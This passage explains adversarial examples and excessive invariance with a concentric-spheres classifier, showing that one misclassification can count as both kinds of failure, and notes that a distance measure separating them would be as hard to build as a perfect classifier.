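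The two failures can involve the same input. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier for the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, which have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier calculates a point's distance from the centre without using the last coordinate, and labels the point "outer" if the result is above 1.15. The last coordinate of a random point is usually about 0.05, so omitting it barely changes the distance, and the classifier made no errors on test data.

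Raising the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere from 0 to 0.83 increases its distance from the centre to √(1 + 0.69), or 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner", which is excessive invariance. This final point is 0.88 from a point on the outer sphere whose last coordinate is 0. Moving from that point to the final point along the outer sphere leaves the true class unchanged but switches the prediction from "outer" to "inner", as in an ordinary adversarial example. The same mistake therefore counts as too little sensitivity from one starting point and too much from the other, although both are nearly the same distance from the misclassified point.

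Separating the two failures by distance alone would require a measure under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. With the measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label.
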